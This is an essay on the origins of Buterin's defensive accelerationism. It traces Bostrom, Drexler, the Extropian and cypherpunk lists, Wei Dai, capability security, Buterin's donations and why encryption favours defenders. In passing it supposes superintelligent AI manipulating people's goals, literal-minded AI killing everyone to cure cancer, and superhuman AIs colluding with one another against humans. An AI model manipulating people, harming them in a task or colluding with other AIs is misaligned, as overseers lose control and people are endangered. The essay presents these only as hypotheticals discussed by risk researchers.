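- Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk, or 1 percent if a superintelligence is there to help.
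- If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or 21 percent. If it comes second, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.
- Now suppose that researchers use the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence. If it comes second, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

The best order depends on how much safety research can accomplish in the meantime, and nobody can measure that well.

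Protective work can also help attackers. Bostrom compares inventions to balls in an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others along. Sometimes people can develop a defense only after they have developed the dangerous technology it protects against.

People who accept differential technological development could still disagree about DNA synthesis. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines medical facilities around the world making a new vaccine from open instructions, with equipment they already have. Bostrom would rather let a small number of closely monitored companies synthesize DNA than allow anybody to buy a machine, and he would discourage amateur biology. If the medical facilities need their own synthesis machines, Buterin's idea conflicts with Bostrom's restrictions.

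A funder can avoid part of this problem by choosing protection that gives an attacker very little. For example, an air filter can remove an engineered virus without revealing how to make one. Buterin thinks equipment that lets people live without long supply chains is also unlikely to be useful for offense. But plenty of research helps both attackers and defenders, and a funder who pays for it also has to consider information hazards, the risks of spreading true information.

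Uncooperative rivals are mainly a problem for the part of the principle that calls for slowing dangerous technologies. A country that develops a vaccine benefits even if its rivals do nothing, but it may fall behind them if it delays a weapon. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would not wait.

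Buterin also expects restraint to break down eventually, though he counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit. But a bomb needs materials that are hard to produce, and governments may find it much harder to monitor a technology that needs only a laptop or a small laboratory.

Faster research could make the timing harder to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive very rapid technological development. Trials and factories may not speed up as much as research. Suppose a weapon takes ten years of research, while the defense against it takes six years of research and three of trials and production. The defense arrives a year before the weapon. If AI makes research ten times faster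 and changes nothing else, the weapon takes one year and the defense 3.6 years, so people are unprotected for 2.6 years.

Whoever controls the AI could use it to develop the defense first, but rivals with similar systems might not. This partly supports the critics who warned Buterin that the defenses might come too late.

### What a decade of delay costs

Effective altruists have a further reason to care more about order than about speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Differential technological development*, argues that material progress must eventually reach its limits. If the world of 1800 had been like the world of 1900, people would have had a much better century, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. But extinction would change everything that came after it.

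This argument is very powerful because so many people might live in the future. Buterin estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, until the Sun grows too hot. If it does, and a billion people are alive at any time, each living for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives on average.

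In 2002 Bostrom proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He acknowledged that morality has other aims. His later paper *Existential Risk* presents Maxipok as a strong practical guide for people with utilitarian concerns.

Buterin starts instead with the sick and poor people whom technology helps today, and says that he is "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology down. He also cares about the distant future, and near the end of *My techno-optimism* he imagines life two billion years from now, but he doesn't base d/acc on multiplying small probabilities by vast populations.

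This affects how much delay Buterin would accept. Ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so if every year counts equally, a ten-year pause is worth it whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Buterin counts the people who would die waiting for a treatment, so he needs a much larger reduction in risk to justify the same pause.

People who doubt that possible future people count as much as living ones can therefore still support d/acc. Buterin also avoids reasoning that could justify almost any form of control, including a tag around everyone's neck, for a slightly better chance of survival. Bostrom can partly answer this objection, because his definition of existential disaster includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and a permanent tyranny might count as that. But Buterin offers no general rule for how many years of medical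 progress people should give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

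## Extropians and nanotechnologists: an earlier meeting of the two traditions

In the 1990s, people who feared that technology might wipe out humanity shared mailing lists with people designing digital money, and some belonged to both groups. They often argued about nanotechnology, and many of their ideas about it came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose proposed defense resembles the one Bostrom recommended in 2002.

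### Active shields

Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), predicted that people would learn to build assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Assemblers might cure diseases and make goods very cheap. But self-copying machines could also spread out of control, and a government could use them to mass-produce weapons. His argument about what to do runs roughly as follows:

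1. Competition and the promised benefits will keep research going somewhere. A laboratory can be small and easy to hide, so nobody could reliably enforce a worldwide ban.
2. A country that stops its own research therefore leaves the lead to someone else, who may be worse.
3. So cooperating democracies should stay ahead, and use their lead to build "active shields". These automated defenses would find and destroy dangerous machines, much as white blood cells attack germs.

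According to a review from Foresight International, the book's premise is that we need more foresight to direct change because we can't slow it down. Drexler also suggested "limited assemblers", which would make only certain products. A later book chapter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization that Drexler co-founded, explains that regulators could approve a design once and let everyone make it cheaply, so people would have less reason to break the safety rules.

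Drexler thus had much of d/acc's reasoning about timing 37 years before Buterin's essay. But he relied on a group of leading powers, and whoever ran a shield that could destroy any dangerous machine on Earth would also decide which machines were dangerous. Buterin doesn't trust any country with that much power. Unlike an air filter, the shield could also be used as a weapon. A contributor to Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the shield concept "seemingly suicidal". He offered the "superswarm option" for discussion as an alternative, but admitted that it was insane in its own way.

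Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy later said it was "highly uncertain" how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding up the technology, so even a funder who accepts Drexler's reasoning may not know whether to hasten or delay it.

### Who was on the Extropian list?

The Extropians were futurists, mostly libertarian, who gathered around Max More's magazine *Extropy* and its mailing list. They hoped to overcome aging and other human limits. Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that they wanted to advance every kind of technology "as fast as possible" and get rid of governments along the way. This creed is closer to e/acc than to d/acc.

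The Extropians list shared readers with the cypherpunks. In June 1994, Wilson (1994) forwarded its latest figures, 24 messages from 21 people, to the cypherpunk list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. He joked to "Tim", probably Timothy May, that the Extropians list "sure has quieted down since your departure".

Popular accounts list many famous members of the Extropians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, for example, repeats a list from Wikipedia that includes Julian Assange. The archives confirm some of these names. In September 1998 the mailing list debated Vernor Vinge's idea of a "singularity", a point at which minds smarter than ours make the future very hard to predict. The surviving posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) include two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong. Posts by the cryptographer Wei Dai also survive from that year.

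The evidence for Bostrom and Szabo is less direct. Hanson says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited both to the debate, but an invitation doesn't prove that either took part. A message from Finney (1998) mentions Vinge's reply to Bostrom, and More remembers Bostrom as a participant in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. Szabo certainly wrote for the magazine. His essay *Smart Contracts* (1996), about agreements that software can carry out, is a partial rewrite of an article from *Extropy*. Ethereum's developers later used the term "smart contract" for the programs that run on their blockchain. CryptoCoinsNews also credits Szabo, Finney and Dai with expert contributions to the list's technical discussions of cryptography.

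In the same comment, More claims that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Bitcoin's inventor used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, and nobody has proved who that was.

Some arguments on the list resemble later ones about d/acc. When a newcomer asked what an active shield was, Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, compared it to a car's airbag and suggested a swarm of tiny robots around a person's body. This made Drexler's defense personal, and so closer to Buterin's. Another subscriber, in *Re: Nanotech Arms Race*, thought there was little point in discussing attack and defense if nanotechnology led to superintelligence. Buterin's critics made a similar objection 25 years later.

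### Wei Dai, from b-money to LessWrong

Wei Dai took part in all of these circles. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records posts to the cypherpunks from 1994, to the Extropians from 1997 and to LessWrong from 2009. He was worried about superintelligence before he joined the cypherpunks. He had read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a hostile superintelligence called the Blight overruns civilizations, and wanted to make the world more secure against anything like it. He soon began writing Crypto++, a free library of encryption software, and studying cryptography led him to the cypherpunks and their politics.

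In November 1998 Dai proposed b-money. Chaum's digital cash needed a bank to keep the list of spent notes, but in Dai's first version of b-money everyone kept a record of how much each pseudonym owned. To pay someone, you would broadcast a signed message and everybody would update their records. Anyone could create new money by solving a hard computing problem. On his home page, *Wei Dai*, he describes b-money as a way for untraceable pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts "without outside help". Bitcoin's founding paper cited it. Ethereum's developers named their smallest unit of currency the wei after him, according to a profile in an online Bitcoin archive, also titled *Wei Dai*.

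Earlier that year, Dai had told the cypherpunks that individuals "cannot hope to compete with governments in the domain of deadly force" (quoted in Bradley 1998, *Re: cypherpunks and guns*). Seven weeks later he asked the Extropians which would become widely available first, personal nuclear weapons or personal protection against them. He hoped that anonymity might protect people, since an attacker can't hit someone he can't find, or that nanotechnology might shield them.

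Sandberg (1998), in *Re: spears versus shields*, expected weapons to come before defenses, because a bomb hidden in a van can kill people at a much greater distance than anyone can detect it. Anonymity wouldn't protect you from a bomb that destroyed your whole neighborhood, or from a disease designed to harm only you. Dai (1998) answered that people should guard their genomes, wear armor made of cooperating nanomachines and put a nuclear detector on every street corner. Leitl (1998) thought engineered bioweapons were the more urgent danger. He also recommended spreading a system over many places and fortifying each one, much as Buterin would later recommend ten small buildings over one large one. In a later message, Sandberg asked more generally, "Can the shields protect better than the spears hurt?"

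By 2012 Dai had largely given up on shields. That year, in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he responded to Szabo, who considered talk of an AI's goals hopelessly vague and thought the useful questions were about computer security. Szabo reasoned that if encryption is strong enough, no program can break it, regardless of the program's intelligence or goals.

Dai had once held a similar view, but he now had two objections. The first was that the economics of security favored attackers "in every field except cryptography". Malware still got into the latest operating systems, and even dedicated security programs had shipped with serious flaws. The second was that security can't be defined without talking about goals. If an AI used a brilliant but mistaken argument to persuade someone in an impregnable fortress to replace their goals with its own, it would be odd to call that person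 secure, even though the AI never broke in. Dai concluded that fully solving security was not very different from building what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. He described Friendly AI as an "offensive approach", because it would protect people by taking over the world.

Szabo replied that law was the other important subject, since it had developed over more than a thousand years among real people with different values. One commenter objected that it's easier to restrain the weak than the strong, so laws that work on people might not work on a superintelligence.

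Dai had therefore asked d/acc's central question and reached a much more pessimistic answer. His second objection applies most strongly to the part of d/acc that Buterin calls info defense, where people disagree about who the attacker is. A tool that helps people find agreement can't detect whether a clever system has misled both sides.

### Mark Miller and programs with fewer permissions

The computer scientist Mark Miller helped develop the virus-safe computing that Szabo hoped for and Dai thought hopeless. In 1988 he and Drexler published papers on "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would buy and sell memory and processing time, so no central program would have to allocate them. This works only if programs can't take resources without paying for them.

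Miller's answer was capability-based security, an approach that dates from the 1960s. On an ordinary computer, a program you start can usually do whatever you can do, so a card game could delete your photographs. In a capability system, a program starts with no permissions and can use only what someone gives it. Each permission works like a key that nobody can forge. Suppose you give a text editor the key to one letter, and the editor passes a read-only key to a spelling checker. If the spelling checker contains a virus, the virus can read that letter and nothing else, so you don't have to decide beforehand whether the spelling checker is trustworthy. According to Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Ch. 1,2*, Miller became the main designer of E, a programming language built on this principle.

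In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann extended the approach to catastrophic technology. They wrote for the Foresight Institute, which Christine Peterson had co-founded with Drexler. They argued that a world safe from superhuman AI must first be safe from ordinary hacking, because AIs would find and exploit the same weaknesses. They saw the main obstacle as a multi-trillion-dollar industry already built on insecure software, and hoped secure systems could grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers had replaced mainframes.

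They also redesigned Drexler's shield so that no single power would run it. Its designs would be public, every country would switch it on at the same time, and the machines would monitor one another. The monitors would reveal information to humans only when they detected something that met criteria agreed in advance. An early experiment was ThinThread, an NSA surveillance program that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the September 11, 2001, attacks.

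This is much closer to d/acc than Drexler's version, and gentler than Bostrom's freedom tag. But Peterson and colleagues admit that the finished system would hold "an effective monopoly of force". They also acknowledge that whoever could build it first might attack before others were ready, and that fear of this could lead even peaceful countries to strike first. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

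Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that one AI system might suddenly overtake everyone else, and thought its designers would have to give it the right goals. Peterson and colleagues answer that people able to constrain such a system should use that ability to prevent the takeover. They would deploy many AIs for different owners and let the AIs check one another. They consider civilization a superintelligence already, and borrow a thought experiment from Miller and Drexler's 1988 work, in which someone passes problems and rewards through a window into a box. Algae or fish in the box can solve very few of the problems. A person can solve more, and an entire industrial civilization vastly more, though it has no single goal.

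The argument leaves out some difficulties. A team may be able to choose the goals of the system it is building but have no way to stop a rival's system. The institutions that check one another today also depend on human employees, who can refuse orders. Superhuman AIs might find it easier to cooperate with one another than with us. Buterin shares some of this doubt, having seen how much work it took to keep one program from dominating Ethereum.

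### How much of this reached Buterin?

Buterin does not credit Drexler, Dai or Miller as influences in his essays. Sandberg, an Extropian, is the best-documented link between that group and d/acc. He debated spears and shields with Dai in 1998, and in 2022 he co-wrote the paper on differential technology development that Buterin cites as an influence. His co-authorship doesn't show that the mailing list shaped the paper.

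Other contacts came too late or were too slight to explain the 2023 essay. Hanson, who debated the singularity in 1998, joined Buterin's d/acc panel in 2024. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson published *Gaming the Future* before Buterin named d/acc. The book recommends voluntary cooperation, supported by cryptography, as an answer to both catastrophe and authoritarian control. The Foresight Institute offered Gitcoin bounties through the book's reading club, so the three had some contact with Ethereum's funding world. In October 2024, Duettmann (2024) wrote that the book explored many themes of the "emerging d/acc community" and referred readers to Buterin's essay. The similarity she noted does not show whether Buterin had read the book.

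### One ideology or several?

Some critics think these movements belong together. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, introduced on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that that movement's prejudices survive in the AI industry, and that companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while they concentrate power.

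The archives support part of this, since the same small group of people helped start several of these movements and carried ideas from one to the next. But belonging to the same groups doesn't show that they held the same views. Szabo dismissed the problem that Yudkowsky devoted his career to. Peterson and colleagues compared Yudkowsky and Bostrom's plans to a search for the perfect dictator. The Extropians wanted every technology quickly, while Bostrom, who had been among them, wanted some delayed. In its notes on the 2024 paper, Globaia points out that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AI.

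That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it's a poor guide to d/acc. Buterin took an idea from effective altruists, one of the groups in the acronym, and used it to argue against the concentration of power that Gebru and Torres also condemn.

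## Vitalik Buterin's dealings with rationalists and effective altruists before 2023

Buterin first encountered effective altruism online. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had absorbed it from LessWrong, the charity evaluator GiveWell and Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. He didn't say when, but by summer 2016 he knew this literature well enough to use its technical terms and to suggest that its writers trade ideas with blockchain designers.

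### Simple rules for clever agents

He made that suggestion in a July 4, 2016 essay, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives that keep a blockchain working. Jaan Tallinn gave Buterin early feedback on the essay, and seven years later he reviewed the first d/acc essay.

Ethereum's developers had just seen how badly rules can go wrong. In June 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, by abusing a function that let members split off from the fund. The code allowed this, though its programmers had not intended it.

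Buterin thought AI safety researchers faced a similar gap between what people write and what they mean. If you tell a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, it may decide that the most reliable method is to kill everyone first. If you forbid killing, it may freeze everyone instead. Researchers called this "edge instantiation". Blockchain designers also write a short set of rules that is hard to change later, and people look for ways to profit from it. Buterin wrote that the problem in both fields is to regulate a very smart system with a "very simple and dumb system". He described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

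Most of the lessons Buterin offered came from blockchains. Some developers were giving a fund's curators enough power to rescue it from an attack, but not enough to do more than moderate damage if they attacked it themselves. Buterin compared this to research on how people could safely interrupt an AI. He also recommended slowing things down. The DAO's rules imposed a long delay on every action, and without it the developers would have had no time to propose rescuing the money.

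Programmers can also use software to prove guarantees about other software, such as that nobody can take a certain action for 48 hours once the curators flip a switch. Buterin didn't expect anyone to prove that a program is honest in general, because human values are too complex to write down, but he thought narrower proofs could rule out some simple bugs in an AI's reward. He thought the biggest lesson was decentralization. If different teams build overlapping parts of a system, one team's mistake is less likely to get past all the others.

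AI safety writers had thought harder about cooperation. A program with public code can commit to treating other programs well if they have made the same commitment, and anyone can check by reading the code. Buterin borrowed one version of this idea from a short story by Alexander, in which two agents agree to pursue the average of their goals. He thought organizations running as code on a blockchain could actually do this.

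The parallel is limited because blockchain rules have to be simple and rigid for thousands of computers to follow them identically, whereas a company can retrain an AI whenever it dislikes the results. People still found the comparison useful. *CryptoXai.wtf*, a note for a later research program on cryptocurrency and AI alignment, opens with Buterin's statement of the shared problem.

The curators with a switch in the 2016 essay are an early version of d/acc's emergency brake for AI hardware. Buterin seems to have learned that approach from Ethereum's accidents and then applied it to AI. The essay doesn't distinguish technologies that help attackers from those that help defenders, or discuss which should be developed first.

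### Gifts to MIRI

Near the end of 2017, Buterin gave $763,970 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work on AI risk. It was the largest gift of that year's fundraiser and the third-largest single contribution MIRI had ever received (MIRI 2018). On May 12, 2021, he unexpectedly gave the institute another 1,050 ether, which MIRI valued at $4,378,159.

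At least one other person in cryptocurrency gave MIRI more than Buterin did. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) thanks an anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017 and now gave tokens from another Ethereum project, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Buterin still ranks high among named supporters. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits him with $5,411,216, including any matching funds his gifts attracted, which is about five times Tallinn's total on the same list.

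These gifts show that Buterin took AI risk seriously well before ChatGPT, but they are weaker evidence that he agreed with MIRI. In 2019 he named MIRI as one of his four main causes, along with the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets; GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people; and the SENS Research Foundation, which works on aging. He admitted that, as an outsider, he found it hard to tell who was doing valuable work and "who is a joker", and noted that even MIRI had critics.

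### What he believed in 2019

Buterin discussed longtermism in a three-hour interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published for 80,000 Hours as *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods*. Robert Wiblin summarized longtermism as the view that the most important moral consequences of our actions lie more than a century ahead. Buterin supported it, but said he preferred actions that look good from many moral perspectives to following one big idea. When Wiblin put the risk of an existential catastrophe between 10 and 90 percent, Buterin said that seemed about right.

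Buterin worried that a superintelligent AI could plausibly kill everyone while pursuing some other goal. MIRI was working on the mathematics of goals for a future AI that might be quite unlike existing ones, while other researchers were trying to make existing systems safer. Buterin wanted both kinds of research, because people might simply keep improving GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, until it could act like a human and then do a bit better. He said none of the benefits of blockchains would matter "if the world gets blown up by an AI", but he planned to keep working on them because that was where his skills lay.

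By then he was also more cautious about his 2016 comparison. He said that AI safety was the harder problem because nobody had faced such an adversary before, events might move much faster, and there might be only one agent to control. The last difference matters for decentralization because a blockchain designer can set self-interested people against one another, which doesn't work with only one agent.

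Buterin feared engineered diseases more than nuclear weapons. He expected a nuclear war to kill about a billion people, mostly by disrupting supply chains, and thought humanity could recover within a couple of decades. His confidence came partly from watching cryptocurrency prices, where he had learned that people in a slump expect it to last forever, though this is weak evidence about recovery from a nuclear war. He worried about biological weapons because making one might not take a billion-dollar program, and people might one day be able to print one.

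If biological weapons became that easy to make, Buterin saw only two stable outcomes. A totalitarian world government could inspect every advanced supply chain, or people could stop living in cities. He had calculated that spreading 7.6 billion people evenly over the Earth's land would put 51 in each square kilometer. A bomb that killed everyone within 5 kilometers would then kill about 4,000 people, compared with nearly 800,000 in a city of 10,000 people per square kilometer. He said that hiring samurai with swords would be more cost-efficient at that density. He conceded that a disease might still spread between scattered homes, perhaps through insects.

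Wiblin doubted that people would give up the enormous economic advantages of cities. Buterin answered that they would have a private incentive to leave, and that remote work and self-driving vehicles were making it easier to live farther out.

Four years before the essay, this is already d/acc's choice between relying on a powerful protector and becoming harder to attack. It also extends his 2017 argument for splitting up a target. In 2019 he still lacked a practical defense that would let people stay in their cities, such as the air filters he recommended in 2023. Between those years, the Covid pandemic began and he received a great deal of money he hadn't asked for.

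### The dog coins

In early 2021 the creators of several joke currencies sent Buterin huge quantities of their coins. The largest gift was about 500 trillion Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens, half the supply, according to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*. He thinks the creators hoped to make the next Dogecoin, the best-known joke currency, by advertising that he owned half of the coins. The price soared, but he expected it to collapse and hurried to get rid of the coins. To do so, he needed a 78-digit number written on a piece of paper in his backpack.

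According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He destroyed about 410 trillion SHIB. In May 2021 he sent 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis. Fortune (2021) valued the gift at over $1 billion, but cautioned that its real worth would depend on the later price. At the same price, his original 500 trillion SHIB would have been worth about $10 billion.

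Nobody could have sold them for that. The nominal value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but that price is only what one buyer paid for a few of them. Suppose a coin last sold for $1, and buyers will take 100 coins at $1, another 100 at 50 cents and another 100 at 10 cents. Someone with 300 coins has a holding nominally worth $300 but can raise only $160. News that a large holder is selling may also scare buyers away.

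The same problem makes reports of Buterin's other gifts that month confusing. A reader commenting on Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation* had seen the gift reported elsewhere as $336 million, a figure that included Dogelon Mars, another joke currency.

Buterin gave a large amount of SHIB to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn that works on existential risks. He later said he had split his remaining SHIB equally between FLI and CryptoRelief. Because so few people were trading the coin, he expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million, but it raised about $500 million.

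That is more than 90 times his listed total for MIRI. The amounts he expected to give are a better guide to his priorities than the dollar totals, which overstate his focus on existential risk. He thought he was giving FLI at most half of what he gave GiveWell. In 2024 he described his gifts from the windfall as "a pretty broad spray", with the largest share going to global public health.

CryptoRelief spent part of its money on medical infrastructure in India and passed part to Balvi, Buterin's pandemic-defense fund. The coins had therefore led him to fund protective technology before he named his program defensive accelerationism. Balvi is also the clearest case in which his thinking might have come from his funding work, since paying for vaccines and cleaner air gives a person reason to ask which inventions protect people.

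FLI may also have influenced him. In a March 2026 post on X, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*, he recalled that FLI had shown him a roadmap in 2021 for reducing biological, nuclear and AI risks. It also covered peace and ways of "helping us know the truth in adversarial contexts". d/acc covers a similar range, from disease to what he calls info defense. But he wrote the post more than two years after *My techno-optimism*, and he may have remembered best the parts of the roadmap that matched his later beliefs.

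Buterin wrote the post to distance himself from FLI. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he was responding to people who connected him with its policy campaigns because of his gift. He thought FLI had since turned toward political and cultural action. FLI justified this by saying that human-level AI was now much closer and that large AI companies were spending heavily on lobbying. Buterin worried that such big campaigns would produce "authoritarian and fragile" solutions and could lead governments to ban open-source AI or favor a single approved company. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he preferred to fund defensive tools and had recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and related systems.

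In 2022 he also gave to causes unrelated to AI. In April he sent 750 ether each to a Ukrainian government fund and a humanitarian charity there, about $5 million in all. He did not announce the gifts, and Fortune (2022) learned of them from the recipients.

### Two kinds of effective altruism

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had "fully identified as EA" when he received the Shiba tokens. But he distinguished the effective altruism he had read about online from what people practiced in person, especially around Berkeley, California. The effective altruists he had read online gave money to proven charities and stayed out of politics, which they saw as thousands of people canceling out one another's efforts. He thought the in-person community focused much more on AI and was more willing to pursue power.

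His main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave heavily to effective altruist causes and political campaigns, and was in prison for fraud by the time of the interview. Buterin pointed out that both Alexander and Yudkowsky had written against breaking ordinary moral rules just because you feel sure you are right. He learned from them to act only in ways you would accept from your opponents, and he thought some AI safety advocates also needed to hear this.

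Buterin had made similar criticisms in 2019, before FTX's collapse gave anyone who had publicly defended effective altruists a reason to draw such a line. He said the movement was too tied to Silicon Valley and hadn't worked out its attitude to politics, though at that time he thought it could do more in politics, not less.

His debt to Alexander and Yudkowsky makes it too simple to credit effective altruists with Buterin's preference for defense and Ethereum with his distrust of central power. A rule against doing what you wouldn't want your opponents to do is also an argument against building a powerful central body, since your opponents may one day run it. Buterin says this way of thinking has informed him "all over the years". He also had a more personal reason to distrust central power. When Wiblin traced his own trust in authority to a comfortable childhood in Australia, Buterin replied,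 "I am from Mother Russia."

### Zuzalu

In the spring of 2023 Buterin brought people from cryptocurrency, longevity research and AI safety to Montenegro, where they lived together for two months in a temporary community called Zuzalu. Their fields overlapped with several of d/acc's concerns. Zuzalu ended about six months before he published *My techno-optimism*, so judging by timing, it is more likely than any earlier gathering to have influenced the essay.

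By 2019, Ethereum's conferences had hosted Stewart Brand on long-term thinking and Aubrey de Grey on life extension, and the community had held workshops with AI safety researchers. Buterin said he wanted Ethereum to be a "broader philosophical community" that formed bonds with like-minded groups. He both spread and collected ideas at these events, but the guest lists don't show which ones changed his mind.

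### Did AI-risk writers shape d/acc?

Buterin's dealings with rationalists and effective altruists shaped the list of dangers in his 2023 essay. He wrote about superintelligent AI in 2016 using LessWrong's vocabulary, and he paid for research on it in 2017. Someone who knew only Ethereum might well have written an essay in 2023 about decentralization and surveillance, but would have been much less likely to give human extinction its own section.

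The case that rationalists and effective altruists influenced Buterin's remedy is weaker. He was already recommending dispersal as a defense in 2017 and 2019, and he had drawn his own lesson from Gitcoin's negative donations. He credits effective altruists with the general rule, and there is no good reason to doubt him, but he may have nearly reached that conclusion himself before finding it in their literature.

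Buterin has a history of independently rediscovering other people's ideas. In 2019 he described tokens that would prove someone had contributed to a public good, which future governments might buy to thank the contributor. Wiblin told him that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed almost exactly this, under the name "impact certificates". Buterin said he didn't know Christiano. The economist Tyler Cowen had remarked that Buterin kept rediscovering results from famous economics papers without knowing the papers existed.

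An early draft of *My techno-optimism*, with the reviewers' comments, could largely settle how much effective altruists influenced Buterin. If he was already sorting technologies by whether they favored attack or defense before he cited anyone, the effective altruists probably gave him a name and a respectable literature for his own idea. If the sorting appeared only after Soares or Tallinn commented, their influence was much greater. FLI's 2021 roadmap would help too, especially if it ranked technologies this way, because Buterin read it two years before he wrote the essay.

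## Does encryption favor the defender, and does that advantage carry over to other fields?

Buterin was comparing fields by whether they favor attackers or defenders almost seven years before the first d/acc essay. In "A Proof of Stake Design Philosophy" (December 2016), he called cryptography one of the very few fields in which conflict still heavily favors the defender. He wrote that castles are easier to destroy than to build, but an ordinary person's elliptic-curve keys can hold out even against a government. This comparison is central to d/acc, though he had not yet proposed using it to choose which technologies to speed up.

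Buterin used the comparison to argue for changing how blockchains protect themselves. He wanted to give a system of cooperating strangers something like the advantage that encryption gives a private message. Bitcoin's miners burn electricity, and an attacker has to spend about as much as all the honest miners together. Under proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in 2022, participants lock up money and lose it if they provably break certain rules. Someone who deposits $1,000 and earns $50 a year for honest work could lose 20 times that much by cheating.

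Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks and a former subscriber to the cypherpunk mailing list, had made a grander version of the claim in *Cypherpunks* (2012), a book of conversations with three other activists. He wrote that "the universe believes in encryption", because encrypting something is easier than decrypting it. He argued that states ultimately rely on force, but that "no amount of coercive force will ever solve a math problem."

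### What one more bit costs

Someone without the key can always try every possible key, which cryptographers call brute force. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key in half that time, which is still far too long to be practical.

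Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search. If the attacker builds a machine a million times faster, the user can cancel the improvement by adding 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. AES, the most common standard for encrypting data, uses 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Moving from 128 to 256 bits therefore adds about 40 percent to the user's work and multiplies the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10³⁸.

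This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can't do better than guessing. The one-time pad, in which two people share a random key as long as the message and use it only once, needs no such assumption. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break it. But the two people first have to exchange all that key material safely, which is the problem public-key cryptography was designed to avoid. Nearly every practical system relies instead on a hardness assumption, an unproven belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem quickly.

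### Shortcuts through an elliptic curve

Public-key cryptography gives an attacker more information than an encrypted message alone would, because everyone can see the public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum use signatures built on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. All users start from the same point, P. Your secret key is a number *k*, and your public key is the point you get by adding *k* copies of P.

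Say *k* is 4,273. Twelve doublings take you from P to 4,096P, and you pass 16P, 32P and 128P on the way. Four additions then give 4,096P + 128P + 32P + 16P + P, which is 4,273P. You have done 16 steps. A thief who knows only that *k* is below 10,000 might need thousands of steps to find it by trial, but she can take a shortcut:

1. She lists the first hundred multiples, from 0P to 99P.
2. She subtracts 100P from your public key again and again, and checks each result against her list.
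3. After 42 subtractions she reaches 73P, which is on the list. So *k* is 42 × 100 + 73.

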